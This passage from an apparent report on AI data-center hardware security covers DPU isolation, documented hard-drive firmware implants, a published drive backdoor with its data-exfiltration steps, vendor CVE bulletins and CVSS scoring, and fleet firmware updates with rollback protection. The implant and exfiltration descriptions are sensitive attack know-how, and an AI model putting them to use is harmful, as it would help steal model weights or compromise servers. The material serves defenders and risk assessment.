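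*SuperNIC* (2021) instead runs network functions as circuits on a programmable chip. Customers can load their own functions or share ones that the provider supplies, and the card isolates their memory and performance. Customers have to trust whoever supplies a shared function, but not each other. *SADRA* also puts its checks in fixed hardware pipelines, so host load doesn't affect how long they take. A small circuit that performs one check is much easier to analyze than a Linux system, but it can't replace all the services that providers run on a DPU.

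These designs matter most where tenants run their own code on the DPU. In NVIDIA's usual arrangement, only the provider does, so the main danger is a bug in one of the provider's services. Newer versions of NVIDIA's deployment guide add networking services and Argus, a program that looks for intruders by reading the host's memory from the DPU. Argus can keep working after an attacker has taken over the host. But the DPU needs permission to read that memory, and an attacker who took over the DPU might be able to use the same permission.

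### What decides whether a DPU helps

A DPU is easiest to justify when a provider rents out whole servers. The tenant controls the host, so the provider has to enforce its network rules outside it. A BlueField in Zero Trust mode can enforce them for each server, even if malware takes over the host. The known flaws weaken this protection, but removing the card would give the tenant at least as much power over the network as exploiting them would.

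A DPU adds less protection when tenants use virtual machines, because a hypervisor already stands between the tenants and the network. It still protects the network if a tenant breaks out of a virtual machine. But emulated devices connect each virtual machine directly to the DPU that enforces the rules, and CVE-2026-65094 showed that a tenant might attack the DPU without compromising the hypervisor first.

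An attacker who takes over a DPU can gain more than one who takes over an ordinary network card. The DPU may run the firewall for the whole server, hold its storage passwords and encryption keys, and connect to the management system. NVIDIA's design increases this risk when a provider runs many services on the same Arm cores, because each service has its own bugs and updates.

A provider can reduce the risk considerably by configuring the card carefully. Zero Trust mode is essential if the tenant controls the host, and the provider should turn off any emulated device that tenants don't need. Running fewer services on the card, each with only the privileges it needs, also helps. The central service should restrict each DPU's agent to reading and reporting on its own server, so that one compromised card can't change the rules for other servers.

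Tenants can protect some of their data from a compromised DPU by encrypting it on the host before it reaches the card. The DPU could still block or delay the traffic, but it couldn't read the contents unless it also had access to the host's memory.

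## Firmware implants in hard drives and other peripherals

According to trulycrisp's *Drive Firmware Security*, investigators of real attacks have found firmware implants only in storage drives, the host's start-up firmware and BMCs. The drive implants, probably made by the US National Security Agency (NSA), are the closest precedent for an attack on a GPU or network card.

### The Equation Group's drive module

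Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a hacking group, active since at least 2001, whose most advanced tool could replace a hard drive's firmware. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found the group partly by luck while studying a computer in the Middle East that several espionage groups had infected. One module on the computer matched none of those groups' malware. It belonged to a larger platform, which Kaspersky named EquationDrug. EquationDrug and its successor, GrayFish, each had a module for reprogramming drives.

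The attackers first had to take over Windows by other means. The module then selected a drive by its serial number and sent it new firmware, using the standard update command along with many undocumented ones. The new firmware survived formatting and reinstallation and gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the drive.

The first version, apparently from 2010, could reprogram six categories of drive from Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung. A 2013 version handled 12 categories and added manufacturers including Micron and OCZ, which made solid-state drives (SSDs).

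Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group but found only a few targeted with the drive module. It concluded that the group probably saved the module for its most valuable targets. The group could have used the module on more victims than Kaspersky found, because Kaspersky recovered the Windows program that installs the firmware. If the attackers deleted that program afterward, an antivirus scan would have had little left to find.

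### IRATEMONK in the NSA's catalogue

The German magazine Der Spiegel revealed an internal NSA catalogue of hacking tools in December 2013. *IRATEMONK* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the catalogue's entry for a drive implant of the same name, which Schneier dates to 2008. The implant made a drive supply a different master boot record, the short program that older computers run from the disk when they start. The NSA could install it remotely or by intercepting a computer during delivery. The entry lists the implant as already deployed.

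Nicholas Weaver explained in a comment on Schneier's page that this would be hard to find because the drive could supply the altered boot record only when the computer starts, then return the genuine one to any program that inspects it later.

Kaspersky did not name the NSA, but a post on the security company F-Secure's blog did (Sean, 2015, *The Equation Group Equals NSA / IRATEMONK*). The evidence is good, because IRATEMONK supported drives from the same four manufacturers as the 2010 module, and Kaspersky noted that one of the Equation Group's code names, GROK, also appears in documents that Der Spiegel published.

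### What the installer reveals

Nobody has published the firmware implant, but trulycrisp analyzed the 2010 installer, the only version with a public sample. The installer carries out one small operation at a time, and the attackers' server controls most of what it does. It keeps data in the drive's system area, which is reserved for the drive's own use and excluded from the storage available to the host. One part of this data is probably the substitute boot program, and another is probably hidden storage for the attackers. Each can hold up to about 33 MB, which is plenty for passwords and encryption keys but far too little for a large model.

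Kaspersky had described a search for certain instructions in Western Digital firmware as part of the installation, but when trulycrisp tried the same checks on a drive with factory firmware, none matched. The checks appear instead to look for an existing implant that has stored the location of its data beside those instructions.

Experts disagree about how much inside knowledge the attackers needed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* reports that Costin Raiu of Kaspersky said they must have had the manufacturers' source code. A more cautious view, from trulycrisp, is that they probably had some internal documents, because the installer relies on so many obscure features of each drive that reverse engineering alone would probably not have revealed them all.

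### A drive backdoor built from public information

In *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor*, Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues (2013) altered the firmware of an ordinary commercial drive using public information and reverse engineering. The drive had a serial port with a diagnostic menu, which let them copy the running firmware out of memory. They then added a small debugger, worked out the format of the update files, and built a modified update. Malware with administrator rights could install this update with the manufacturer's own tool.

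The backdoor changes data as the drive writes it. When the host sends a block, the drive first holds it in a cache and confirms receipt. The backdoor checks the block as it moves from the cache to the disk and replaces the contents if they include a secret trigger. For example, it could recognize part of the program that checks passwords and store a version that lets the attacker in.

Write speed fell from 37.91 to 37.57 MB per second, about 0.9 percent. The team saw larger changes when it swapped the drive's cable. With the operating system's file cache on, as it normally is, the team could not measure any difference.

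The same trick can get data out of a server without adding any software to the host:

1. The attacker posts a comment on a web forum whose database is on the drive. The comment contains the trigger and the number of a disk sector.
2. When the database saves the comment, the backdoor replaces its text with the contents of that sector.
3. The attacker reloads the page and reads the data.

The attacker has to wait until the host drops the original comment from its file cache, but can speed this up by posting many more comments. The team tested this part only on an emulated drive, because its firmware became unstable on the real drive when reading several blocks in a row. The emulated drive copied data at 74 KB per second and retrieved the server's password file in 40 seconds. At that rate, copying a 14 GB model would take just over two days. The attack would probably be slower on an AI server,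 because the test machine had only 1 GB of memory and a larger file cache takes longer to fill.

Zaddach and colleagues concluded that moderately funded criminals could build such a backdoor. This conclusion is compatible with Kaspersky's view that almost no other group could match the Equation Group, because Zaddach's team attacked one product and the Equation Group supported a dozen categories of drives.

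Other people have since confirmed that a skilled individual can compromise a single drive's firmware. Jeroen Domburg independently presented a similar attack in 2013, in which a Western Digital drive altered data as the host read it. In 2026 a hobbyist reverse-engineered several drives to break into the Xbox 360, according to Hackaday's *Hacking Hard Drive Firmware* (2026).

BadUSB, which Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell presented in 2014, extended the idea to USB devices. They reprogrammed a memory stick's controller so the stick could also act as a keyboard and type commands into the computer. This worked because a computer lets a USB device declare what kind of device it is.

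### Four conditions for an implant

The drive implants worked because the drives accepted altered firmware, had hidden commands that gave access to their internals, gave owners no reliable way to read the firmware back, and handled the data the attackers wanted. The table compares current hardware.

| Device | Accepts altered firmware | Hidden access to internals | Owner can read the true firmware | Data it handles |
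|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center SSD | Not if the signature check is sound | Yes, usually locked | No | Everything stored, though the host can encrypt it first |
| ConnectX network card | No, with secure firmware update | Restricted | No | Network traffic and host memory |
| BlueField-3 DPU | No | Restricted, depending on the mode | Partly, by logging in to the Arm cores | Network traffic, host memory and sometimes storage passwords |
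| NVIDIA data-center GPU | No | Yes, but on the GA100 only heavy-secure code can open it | Only the GSP's file on disk | Model weights in use, usually unencrypted |

### Signature checks on current SSDs

Firmware signing has removed the easiest route to an implant on GPUs and NVIDIA's network cards, but protection on SSDs varies much more. trulycrisp finds that modern drives generally encrypt their firmware and often sign it. Western Digital's *Protect Your Drive* describes a chain of trust at start-up, rollback protection and separate signing keys for different customers. These protections are comparable to NVIDIA's, but the description is the manufacturer's own.

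Lutra Security's *Phison PS3111-S11 Controller Firmware Signature Verification Bypass* (2026) describes a flaw, published on August 31, 2026, in a controller chip that many companies use in cheap SSDs. The chip checks an update's signature against a public key stored inside the same update, so an attacker can create a new pair of keys, sign altered firmware with the private key and include the public key. The flaw has a severity of 9.3 out of 10, even though the attacker needs administrator rights. A Hopper GPU avoids this problem only if it checks the host's key against a value in the chip.

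trulycrisp found that the S11's protection is even weaker than this. The signature is optional, and at start-up the controller checks only a checksum, which an attacker can recalculate. Correcting the update check would therefore not stop somebody who wrote to the flash by another route.

Consumer drives such as the Kingston A400 use the S11 controller, and there is no sign that data-center SSDs share the flaw. But a drive's brand is a poor guide to its security. Kioxia, for instance, has sold consumer drives with this controller and also supplies drives for NVIDIA's DGX B200 servers. A buyer would have to ask where each model stores the key and whether it checks the signature at every start.

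Even a reliable firmware check doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the running firmware. Zaddach and colleagues expected such bugs to be easy to exploit because the drives they examined had none of the usual defenses. *CertiFlash* (2026) describes a way to prove that the part of an SSD's firmware that maps storage addresses to flash cannot break certain rules, much as NVIDIA does with SPARK. It proves which checks are sufficient to enforce those rules, but a manufacturer would still have to build them into the firmware.

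### Vendor commands

According to trulycrisp, all modern drives have undocumented commands because manufacturers need them for production and repairs. Some can read the controller's memory or write directly to the flash. Drives normally lock the sensitive commands until the user answers a cryptographic challenge. The quality of these locks varies. The S11 uses a homemade cipher based on a checksum, while Western Digital says that it ships its enterprise drives with debug ports disabled and that the drives authenticate any command to enable debugging.

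Accelerators have similar hidden access mechanisms, such as the GA100's override registers. But an attacker on a GPU usually has to find a bug first, whereas the Equation Group could apparently send commands the drives already accepted.

### Reading back the firmware

Kaspersky pointed out that a drive's own firmware carries out any request to check or replace it, so an implant can fake the result. *Pandora's Box in Your SSD* (Wertenbroek and Dassatti, 2024) describes a malicious drive, built with the modern NVMe interface, that runs custom firmware. Such a drive could presumably report whatever firmware version the host expects, as could a compromised GPU or network card. Attestation is meant to solve this by having a more trusted part of the device sign the report.

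Kaspersky's view that an infected drive is almost impossible to clean and should be replaced is probably too pessimistic for some models. According to trulycrisp, a technician can usually make a drive start in a recovery mode, often with a jumper on the circuit board. The drive then runs code from read-only memory instead of the stored firmware, and on drives like those with the S11, the technician can load a clean program to examine the flash. This is too slow for routine checks on thousands of servers. If a manufacturer locks the recovery mode to keep attackers out, investigators can't use it either.

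A drive stores all its firmware permanently, so a single change can last for the drive's lifetime, whereas a GPU's GSP firmware is reloaded at each start.

### What the device can reach

A drive implant can reinfect the host unusually easily, because the host runs programs that the drive supplies and the implant can alter one of them after every reinstallation. Secure Boot now makes the original IRATEMONK method much harder, since the host rejects a boot program without a valid signature, but it doesn't cover every program on the disk. A GPU or network card mostly handles data that the host never runs, so an implant there would need direct memory access or a driver bug to reinfect the host.

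A drive can use direct memory access too, and Zaddach and colleagues warned that the drive could steal the host's encryption key this way if no IOMMU blocks it. Encryption by the host protects stored data from an implant as long as the key is safe, but the drive's own encryption does not. *CertiFlash* cites D-Shield, a design in which the CPU encrypts data and verifies that the drive returns it unchanged.

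Operators can keep model weights from a malicious drive by encrypting them, but not from a malicious GPU, which has to use them decrypted. A GPU implant would be harder to install than the Equation Group's hard drive implants, but more useful for stealing a model.

A GPU or network card implant could also work on more of its targets than a hard drive implant. Zaddach and colleagues noted that Seagate and Western Digital made almost 90 percent of hard drives, which reduced the work of adapting a backdoor to new models. AI data centers often contain thousands of identical GPUs and network cards, so an attacker could reuse one implant throughout the cluster. In 2013 the team also warned that somebody could lease a server, infect its drive and return it for the next customer. A customer who rents a whole GPU server today could do the same if any device in it accepts altered firmware.

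## What vendor security bulletins show

Most of what outsiders know about firmware flaws comes from manufacturers' security bulletins, which are useful for deciding what to update but are a poor measure of how secure a device is.

### How to read a bulletin

A bulletin usually covers one product or product family and lists the flaws that an update fixes. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a worldwide catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. The bulletin also lists the affected versions and each flaw's weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of programming and design mistakes. NVIDIA assigns the CVE numbers and severity scores for its own products.

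CVE-2024-0105, a flaw in ConnectX firmware that NVIDIA disclosed on October 29, 2024, is a typical example. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-0105 Detail*, an attacker may cause "an improper handling of insufficient privileges issue", which may lead to denial of service, data tampering and limited information disclosure. The weakness class, CWE-274, has the same name and means that the firmware does something wrong when a user lacks the privileges for an action.

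cert.dk's *CVE-2024-0105 (GCVE-0-2024-0105)* (2024) gives the affected versions. For regular releases, these are all versions before 41.1000, and older cards and long-term releases have their own limits. An administrator can therefore find out whether a card needs an update, but not which command is faulty or whether some setting on the server already blocks the attack.

### Working out the score for CVE-2024-0105

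NVIDIA scores flaws with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a number. The answers form a short code called a vector. The table lists the eight parts of this flaw's vector from OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0105* (2024), which gives a score of 8.9.

| Part of the vector | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
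| AV:A (attack vector) | The attacker must be on the same or a neighboring network | 0.62 |
| AC:L (attack complexity) | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:L (privileges required) | The attacker needs an ordinary account | 0.68 |
| UI:N (user interaction) | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| S:C (scope) | The damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component | Changes the formula |
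| C:L (confidentiality) | The attacker can read some data | 0.22 |
| I:H (integrity) | The attacker can seriously tamper with data | 0.56 |
| A:H (availability) | The attacker can shut the component down | 0.56 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.849.
2. Convert the result into an impact score, using the formula for a changed scope: 7.52 × (0.849 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.849 − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 5.97.
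3. Calculate how easy the attack is: 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.27.
4. Add the two, multiply by 1.08 because the scope changed, and round up to one decimal place: 1.08 × (5.97 + 2.27) = 8.899, which becomes 8.9.

If the damage stayed inside the card, the score would be only 7.6. The formula would drop the factor of 1.08, calculate the impact differently and reduce the value for PR:L from 0.68 to 0.62. A changed scope makes sense for a network card because its firmware handles other tenants' traffic and can write to host memory. However, the score doesn't reflect whether the server has an IOMMU in strict mode, which could contain much of the damage.

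Flaws with similar scores can differ greatly in what an attacker gains. If CVE-2024-0105 let an attacker read all the data instead of some of it, it would score 9.0 and count as critical. CVE-2025-23350, the flaw that a tenant can reach through a virtual function, has that score. If CVE-2024-0105 required local access, it would score 8.7, the same as the matching BlueField flaw, CVE-2024-0106.

Other organizations may rate the same flaws very differently. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed a group of GPU driver flaws, the worst scoring 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) rates every flaw in that group as low, probably because an attacker first needs access to the computer. TechRadar counts 14 flaws in the group, while Cybersecurity Help counts 15.

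The word "local" can also mislead administrators. In the forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company that maintains GPU servers on a closed network asked whether it had to install the May update, since the worst flaw needed local access. Anyone who can run a program on the server has local access, so isolating the network from the internet does not remove the risk. On a shared GPU server, every user who submits a job has this access.

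### What a bulletin leaves out

NVIDIA's descriptions rarely explain what causes a flaw. *2025 Bulletins*, a searchable copy of some of NVIDIA's announcements, says only that one Linux driver flaw from October 2025 might let an attacker trigger a null pointer dereference, which usually crashes a program. It doesn't name the faulty function or the input that triggers the flaw. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* noted that nobody outside NVIDIA yet knew how attacks on the flaws fixed in that month's update might work or whether they were already happening.

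Vague descriptions give customers time to update, but they also keep defenders from looking for signs of an attack or finding the same mistake in other products. GCVE gives NVIDIA's CVE records a grade of C, or 65 out of 100, based on 326 records over 180 days.

Bulletins also rarely show whether attackers have used a flaw. CISA's entry for CVE-2024-0105 lists no exploitation, but the agency made that assessment within ten hours of the CVE record's publication, so it is weak evidence about what happened afterward. vuln.today, a vulnerability-tracking site, counted 94 NVIDIA flaws over 90 days in mid-2026. None was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used, and only two had public attack code. Those counts are reassuring for drivers and server software, where security products have some chance of noticing an attack, but less so for firmware.

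### Firmware flaws by component and type

NVIDIA publishes most firmware flaws alongside flaws in ordinary software, so any count depends on which flaws are treated as firmware flaws. The table below lists flaws in code that runs on a device's own processor or starts the computer. NVIDIA disclosed each one in 2025 or 2026, with a description that identifies both the type of mistake and its location. The table counts each CVE number once and contains 15 flaws, which are a sample, not a full total.

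| Component | Memory errors | Missing privilege checks | Faulty verification | Information leaks | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ConnectX and BlueField | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NVSwitch chips and NVLink switches | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The network card row consists of CVE-2025-23350, CVE-2025-23351 and CVE-2026-65094, the flaw in BlueField's emulated network card. It leaves out flaws whose published summaries are too vague for them to be classified, such as CVE-2025-23262, which Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026) lists for ConnectX cards. The switch row includes NVOS, the switches' operating system, because it runs on the switch's own processor. The information leak is a DGX Spark flaw in which the firmware reuses a resource and can expose data from its previous use.

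The rule excludes a serious DGX Spark flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in May 2026, because the flaw is in the operating system's image, not the firmware. According to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), machines built from the same base image had identical keys, which could let an attacker impersonate one of them.

Memory errors, such as writes or reads outside a buffer and the use of invalid pointers, make up about half of the sample. NVIDIA's work with the SPARK language targets these errors. SPARK would help less with missing privilege checks, because its proof tool can find them only if the programmer has specified who may do what. Memory errors may be overrepresented in the sample, since automated tools find them more easily than permission design mistakes.

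The table has no row for GPUs because the public totals don't separate GPU firmware from GPU drivers. On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver package, 63 of high severity and 35 of medium. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that they affect the Windows and Linux kernel drivers and the firmware, among other parts, but doesn't give a count for each. The package includes the GSP firmware, so some of the flaws may be there. The types of flaw are similar to those in the table. They include memory errors, integer overflows, poor access control and type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another.

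The same announcement covers 114 flaws in total, 16 of them outside the driver package. These 16 are apparently in the vGPU software, which has at least one critical flaw. Any in the Virtual GPU Manager aren't firmware flaws, because that program runs on the host, but they matter as much as firmware flaws do to a provider that splits GPUs between tenants. In 2025, NVIDIA fixed several flaws that let a malicious virtual machine corrupt the manager's memory and possibly run code there.

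### The DGX Spark flaws

The most detailed public record of flaws in NVIDIA's recent firmware is for a desktop computer, the DGX Spark. In November 2025, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in it, all found by the company's own offensive security team. The worst, CVE-2025-33187, is in a component called SROOT. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* reports that an attacker with privileged access could use it to reach protected areas of the chip and possibly run code there.

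The score for this flaw, 9.3, doesn't fit its description. In CVSS 3.1, a flaw that requires high privileges can't score more than 9.1, even if an attacker can exploit it over the internet. A local attack that requires no privileges can score 9.3. Either the flaw is easier to exploit than the description suggests, or NVIDIA scored it too high. An administrator can't tell which from the published information, so it is safer to assume the flaw is easier to exploit.

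Other SROOT flaws are minor. Mondoo lists one, scored only 3.2, that could make the firmware run its steps in the wrong order or skip some. NVIDIA assumed that its effects could spread beyond the vulnerable component (a changed scope), but the score stayed low because NVIDIA also assumed that the attacker would need high privileges and could do only limited damage.

NVIDIA disclosed five more DGX Spark firmware flaws in August 2026. Three of them score 8.2, according to *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026). One of these, CVE-2026-47626, lets a privileged attacker write outside a buffer in the system firmware and possibly run code. Without the change of scope in its vector (listed in full in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47626*, 2026), the flaw would score 6.7 and be rated medium instead of high.

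That seems reasonable, because an administrator already controls the operating system but shouldn't be able to change the code that runs before it. A fourth flaw in the group lets a privileged user bypass the password protecting the start-up settings, according to vuln.today's *Dgx Spark*.

NVIDIA credits Alex Matrosov with finding four of the five flaws. A 2021 acknowledgement lists him as a member of NVIDIA's product security team, so he knew the company's products well. The flaws are only indirect evidence about servers, which use different chips. But one experienced researcher found four flaws in a system that NVIDIA's own team had examined less than a year earlier, so similar flaws probably remain in other products.

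### AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel also use CVE numbers, weakness classes and CVSS scores. AMD's graphics bulletins cover Radeon consumer cards and Instinct accelerators, and list the fixed version for each product. The descriptions often name the component with the flaw, such as the secure processor or the power management firmware, which makes it easier to separate firmware flaws from driver flaws than in NVIDIA's bulletins.

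Intel often gives both CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 scores. It also commonly states whether its own employees found a flaw, which helps readers judge how much of a rise in reported flaws comes from the company's own testing. NVIDIA only occasionally names its own teams in its acknowledgements.

Comparing the companies' vulnerability totals would not show whose accelerators are safest. Each company groups its products differently, and a flaw in a component that many products share may get one CVE number or several. Researchers also have more reason to examine NVIDIA's GPUs because far more AI data centers use them.

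### Why the counts are rising

The tracking site stack.watch counted 418 NVIDIA vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November 17, up from 174 in all of 2025. Most of these vulnerabilities are weak evidence about firmware. The site's 50 newest entries are all in software, such as tools for training models and scheduling jobs, and 13 of them are in one product, OpenShell. NVIDIA now publishes much more software than it used to, so its total would rise even if its firmware stayed the same.

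Older totals are also unreliable. The site lists only 34 vulnerabilities for 2024, but NVIDIA's bulletins from that year cover 62 flaws with 2024 CVE numbers alone. The apparent fivefold increase from 2024 to 2025 is therefore largely due to flawed data.

The increase in reported GPU driver flaws is real. NVIDIA's September 2026 announcement lists 98, more than three times the 27 in its four 2024 driver bulletins combined or the 29 in its largest driver bulletin from 2018 to early 2025. The likely reason is that somebody searched existing code much more thoroughly. Drivers do change and grow, but NVIDIA is unlikely to have suddenly introduced that many new flaws.

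NVIDIA's own staff probably found the September flaws, if most of them have numbers from CVE-2026-47488 to CVE-2026-47605. NVIDIA's acknowledgements list no outside researcher for any CVE in that range, which includes CVE-2026-47574, a keyword in Security NEXT's article. The company's security team had already found 20 flaws in the DGX A100 in 2022 and 13 in the DGX H100 in 2023, before the 14 in the DGX Spark. These counts depend as much on which product the team was examining as on how secure each product was.

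AI may have helped find these flaws. NVIDIA credits Tencent's automated discovery engine, Atuin, with one flaw and thanks an AI testing agent from the security company Wiz. People who report flaws don't always say what tools they used, so the credits probably understate AI's role. The sudden appearance of about a hundred flaws is what one would expect if a company ran an automated search over a large body of code, but a large manual review could produce the same result.

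Fuller disclosure could also raise the count. NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23350, for example, months before disclosing it. If the company now assigns CVE numbers to fixes it would once have released without one, the count will rise even though customers are no less safe. On October 1, 2026, NVIDIA began publishing bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats. This makes flaws easier to track but doesn't by itself explain an increase that began earlier.

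More searching is the best-supported explanation for the September increase, with AI as a plausible but unproven cause. If so, a high count can be a good sign, because NVIDIA has found the flaws and can fix them. A low count is harder to interpret. For example, only one of the three switch flaws in the table is in the NVSwitch chip itself, but few outsiders have the hardware or documentation to look for more.

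## Updating firmware across a large fleet and blocking downgrades

After NVIDIA publishes a security bulletin, a vulnerable device stays vulnerable until somebody installs the new firmware and restarts it. In a data center with thousands of servers, this can take months. Even then, an attacker may be able to reinstall the old version, because its signature is still valid.

### The delay for CVE-2025-23299

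CVE-2025-23299 lets an attacker with high privileges run code on ConnectX and BlueField cards. Vulners dates NVIDIA's bulletin on it to October 21, 2025. Dell published the matching advisory for PowerEdge servers, *DSA-2026-121* (2026), 133 days later, on March 3, 2026.

NVIDIA had fixed the flaw well before the bulletin. GCVE lists the first safe version in each release series. The one for the 2023 series, 39.5050, appears in NVIDIA's release table under June 2025. The safe version for the 2024 series was out by July 7, when NVIDIA (2025) last updated its release notes. Those notes mention security hardening but no specific flaw. Fixed firmware existed almost eight months before Dell's advisory.

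The date of the advisory probably overstates the wait for the firmware itself. Dell had already listed the same packages for most of the affected cards on February 26, in an advisory about other flaws, and may have offered them for download earlier. The wait was even longer for those other flaws, since Dell's advisory came 177 days after NVIDIA's bulletin, which Vulners dates to September 2, 2025, and Dell didn't add the ConnectX-5 until March 11. Both cases took more than four months, but two cases from one server maker can't establish a typical delay.

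Customers can't always avoid the wait by getting firmware directly from NVIDIA. A ConnectX card accepts only firmware for its model, and server makers often sell cards under their own model identifiers. Those cards would reject NVIDIA's general image. Dell, however, supplies no updates for the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 and refers customers to NVIDIA, so the owner of one Dell server may need fixes for the same flaw from two companies.

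Dell's packages for the ConnectX-7, the ConnectX-8 and two ConnectX-6 models already included the fix for CVE-2025-23350, the critical flaw that a tenant can reach through a virtual function, four months before NVIDIA disclosed it. The packages for the ConnectX-5 and the ConnectX-6 VPI were older than the safe versions that Lutra Security lists, so customers who had followed the March advisory on those cards had to update again in July. This is a good reason to install the newest suitable version instead of the oldest one that fixes a known flaw.

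### Updating one server

An operator normally tries a new package on a few servers first, because faulty firmware could otherwise disable a whole cluster. The operator then drains each remaining server by giving it no new work and waiting for its current jobs to finish or move elsewhere.

NVIDIA's procedure for the DGX H100 and H200 then takes six steps:

1. The operator stops all GPU activity, including monitoring. Even the command that displays a GPU's status can prevent the VBIOS update, and a heavy load can leave a component unusable.
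2. The operator updates the BMC and restarts it.
3. The BMC updates the motherboard's components and then the GPU board, including the VBIOS and the NVSwitches.
4. The operator restarts the server, checks the versions, and copies the new BMC and start-up firmware over the backup copies.
5. The operator disconnects all power for five to six minutes.
6. The operator updates the network cards and drives and restarts the server again.

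NVIDIA estimates that updating the firmware takes 90 minutes for the two boards and 30 minutes for the ConnectX-7 cards. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the root-of-trust chips and programmable logic chips start their new firmware only after a complete loss of power. Disconnecting the power requires either a power strip that the operator can switch remotely or a person at the rack.

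A device can therefore store new firmware without running it. In the forum thread *BlueField-2*, a user could sometimes write a new image to the card but could never complete the restart, so the card kept running an old version. An operator who recorded only successful writes would count that card as patched. Checking the running version afterward catches this mistake, but only a signed report from the device can rule out a false version number from compromised firmware.

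### Update and inventory tools

With two industry standards, an operator can update many kinds of device using one tool. Redfish is a web interface that lets the operator's software read firmware versions from a BMC and send it new packages. The BMC then uses PLDM (Platform Level Data Model) to update the devices inside the server. Each device requests the image piece by piece, checks it, stores it and waits for a command to activate it. The operator does not need to log in to the host, which is useful when a tenant controls it.

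NVIDIA's tool, nvfwupd, uses Redfish to update servers one after another or, from version 2.0.5, in parallel. In NVIDIA's examples for the DGX B200, updating the motherboard took about 31.5 minutes. At that rate, updating 10,000 servers one at a time would take about 219 days.

The same examples show why an operator needs its own record of which version each device should run. For one server, nvfwupd marked all 60 firmware entries as out of date, even though the package contained no firmware for 34 of them and the two NVSwitches already had the version it contained.

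Some devices still need separate handling. NVIDIA's main tool for ConnectX cards runs on the host. On the DGX H100, the BMC can update one Micron drive directly only if the drive already has firmware version E2MU300. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists E2MU200, so an operator who followed that release would apparently have to update the drive once from the host before the BMC could update it.

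An interrupted update can leave a device unable to start. The Open Compute Project (OCP), in which large data-center operators and their suppliers write shared hardware specifications, has one that describes how a BMC can load good firmware onto such a device.

### Why servers end up with different versions

NVIDIA releases firmware for its DGX servers in bundles, which are sets of versions meant to work together. It lists six bundles for the DGX H100 and H200 from April 2025 to July 2026, about one every three months. An operator who needs an urgent fix for one network card can wait for the next bundle or install the fix alone, but installing it alone leaves the server with a combination of versions that isn't in any bundle.

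Firmware also has to match the software that uses it. In 2024-series firmware for the ConnectX-7, NVIDIA changed how programs run on the card's built-in processor. The *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* recommend updating those programs and their development kit along with the firmware. Firmware from October 2025 onward no longer works with two older releases of NVIDIA's update tools, according to NVIDIA's *Changes in This Release*. An operator may therefore have to test and replace several pieces of host software to install one security fix.

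According to NVIDIA's documentation, installing a new operating system on a BlueField also updates its network firmware unless the administrator turns off the firmware update. Two cards with the same operating system can therefore have different network firmware.

NVIDIA maintains its long-term support series for up to three years, so several safe versions exist at once. Customers use these series to avoid new features that might cause problems.

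A replacement part arrives with whatever firmware it had at the factory or in its previous server. Updating it may take more than one step. Supermicro tells customers with H100 firmware older than version 1.1.2 to install that version before any newer one, and to contact support if they need a copy. In the thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, owners whose VBIOS was too old for confidential computing got a newer version from their server vendor.

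Large training jobs cause longer delays. One job may use thousands of GPUs, and removing a single server can stop all of it unless the operator has a spare ready. Operators can save the job's progress and restart it, but each interruption wastes computing time. Updating 10,000 servers 100 at a time, with two hours for each group, would take a little over eight days if every server were free when its turn came and no update failed.

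On a network with no internet connection, somebody also has to bring in the packages by hand. This may soon become harder for ConnectX cards. Customers need reference measurements of the firmware to check a card's signed report, and NVIDIA plans to move these from the download to an online service.

### What a small failure rate means for a large fleet

A server like the DGX B300 has 22 devices to update, counting only its GPUs, NVSwitches, ConnectX cards, BlueFields and PCIe switches. A company with 10,000 of these servers would have 220,000 devices to update. If 0.5 percent of the updates failed, 1,100 devices would stay unpatched.

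The number of affected servers depends on how the failures are distributed. If each device fails independently, the chance that a server has at least one unpatched device is 1 − 0.995<sup>22</sup>, or about 10.4 percent, so the failures would affect about 1,040 servers. If all the devices in a server fail together, for example because its BMC stopped responding, the same 1,100 failures would affect only 50 servers, which are much easier to find and repair.

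The failure rate here is an assumption, and 22 devices is a low count. NVIDIA's B200 example has 60 entries, and independent failures at the same rate would leave about 2,600 servers with at least one of them unpatched.

### How rollback protection works

Rollback protection usually relies on a security version, a number in the signed image that is separate from the ordinary version number. The manufacturer raises the security version only to block earlier releases.

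Suppose a card's current firmware has security version 3 and the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw:

1. The manufacturer gives the fixed firmware security version 4 and signs it.
2. The card checks the signature, then compares the 4 with the minimum stored in its fuses or other protected memory. The minimum is still 3, so the card accepts the image.
3. The card starts the new firmware. Once this has worked, it raises the minimum to 4.
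4. If somebody later tries to install the old image, the card sees that 3 is below the minimum and rejects it.

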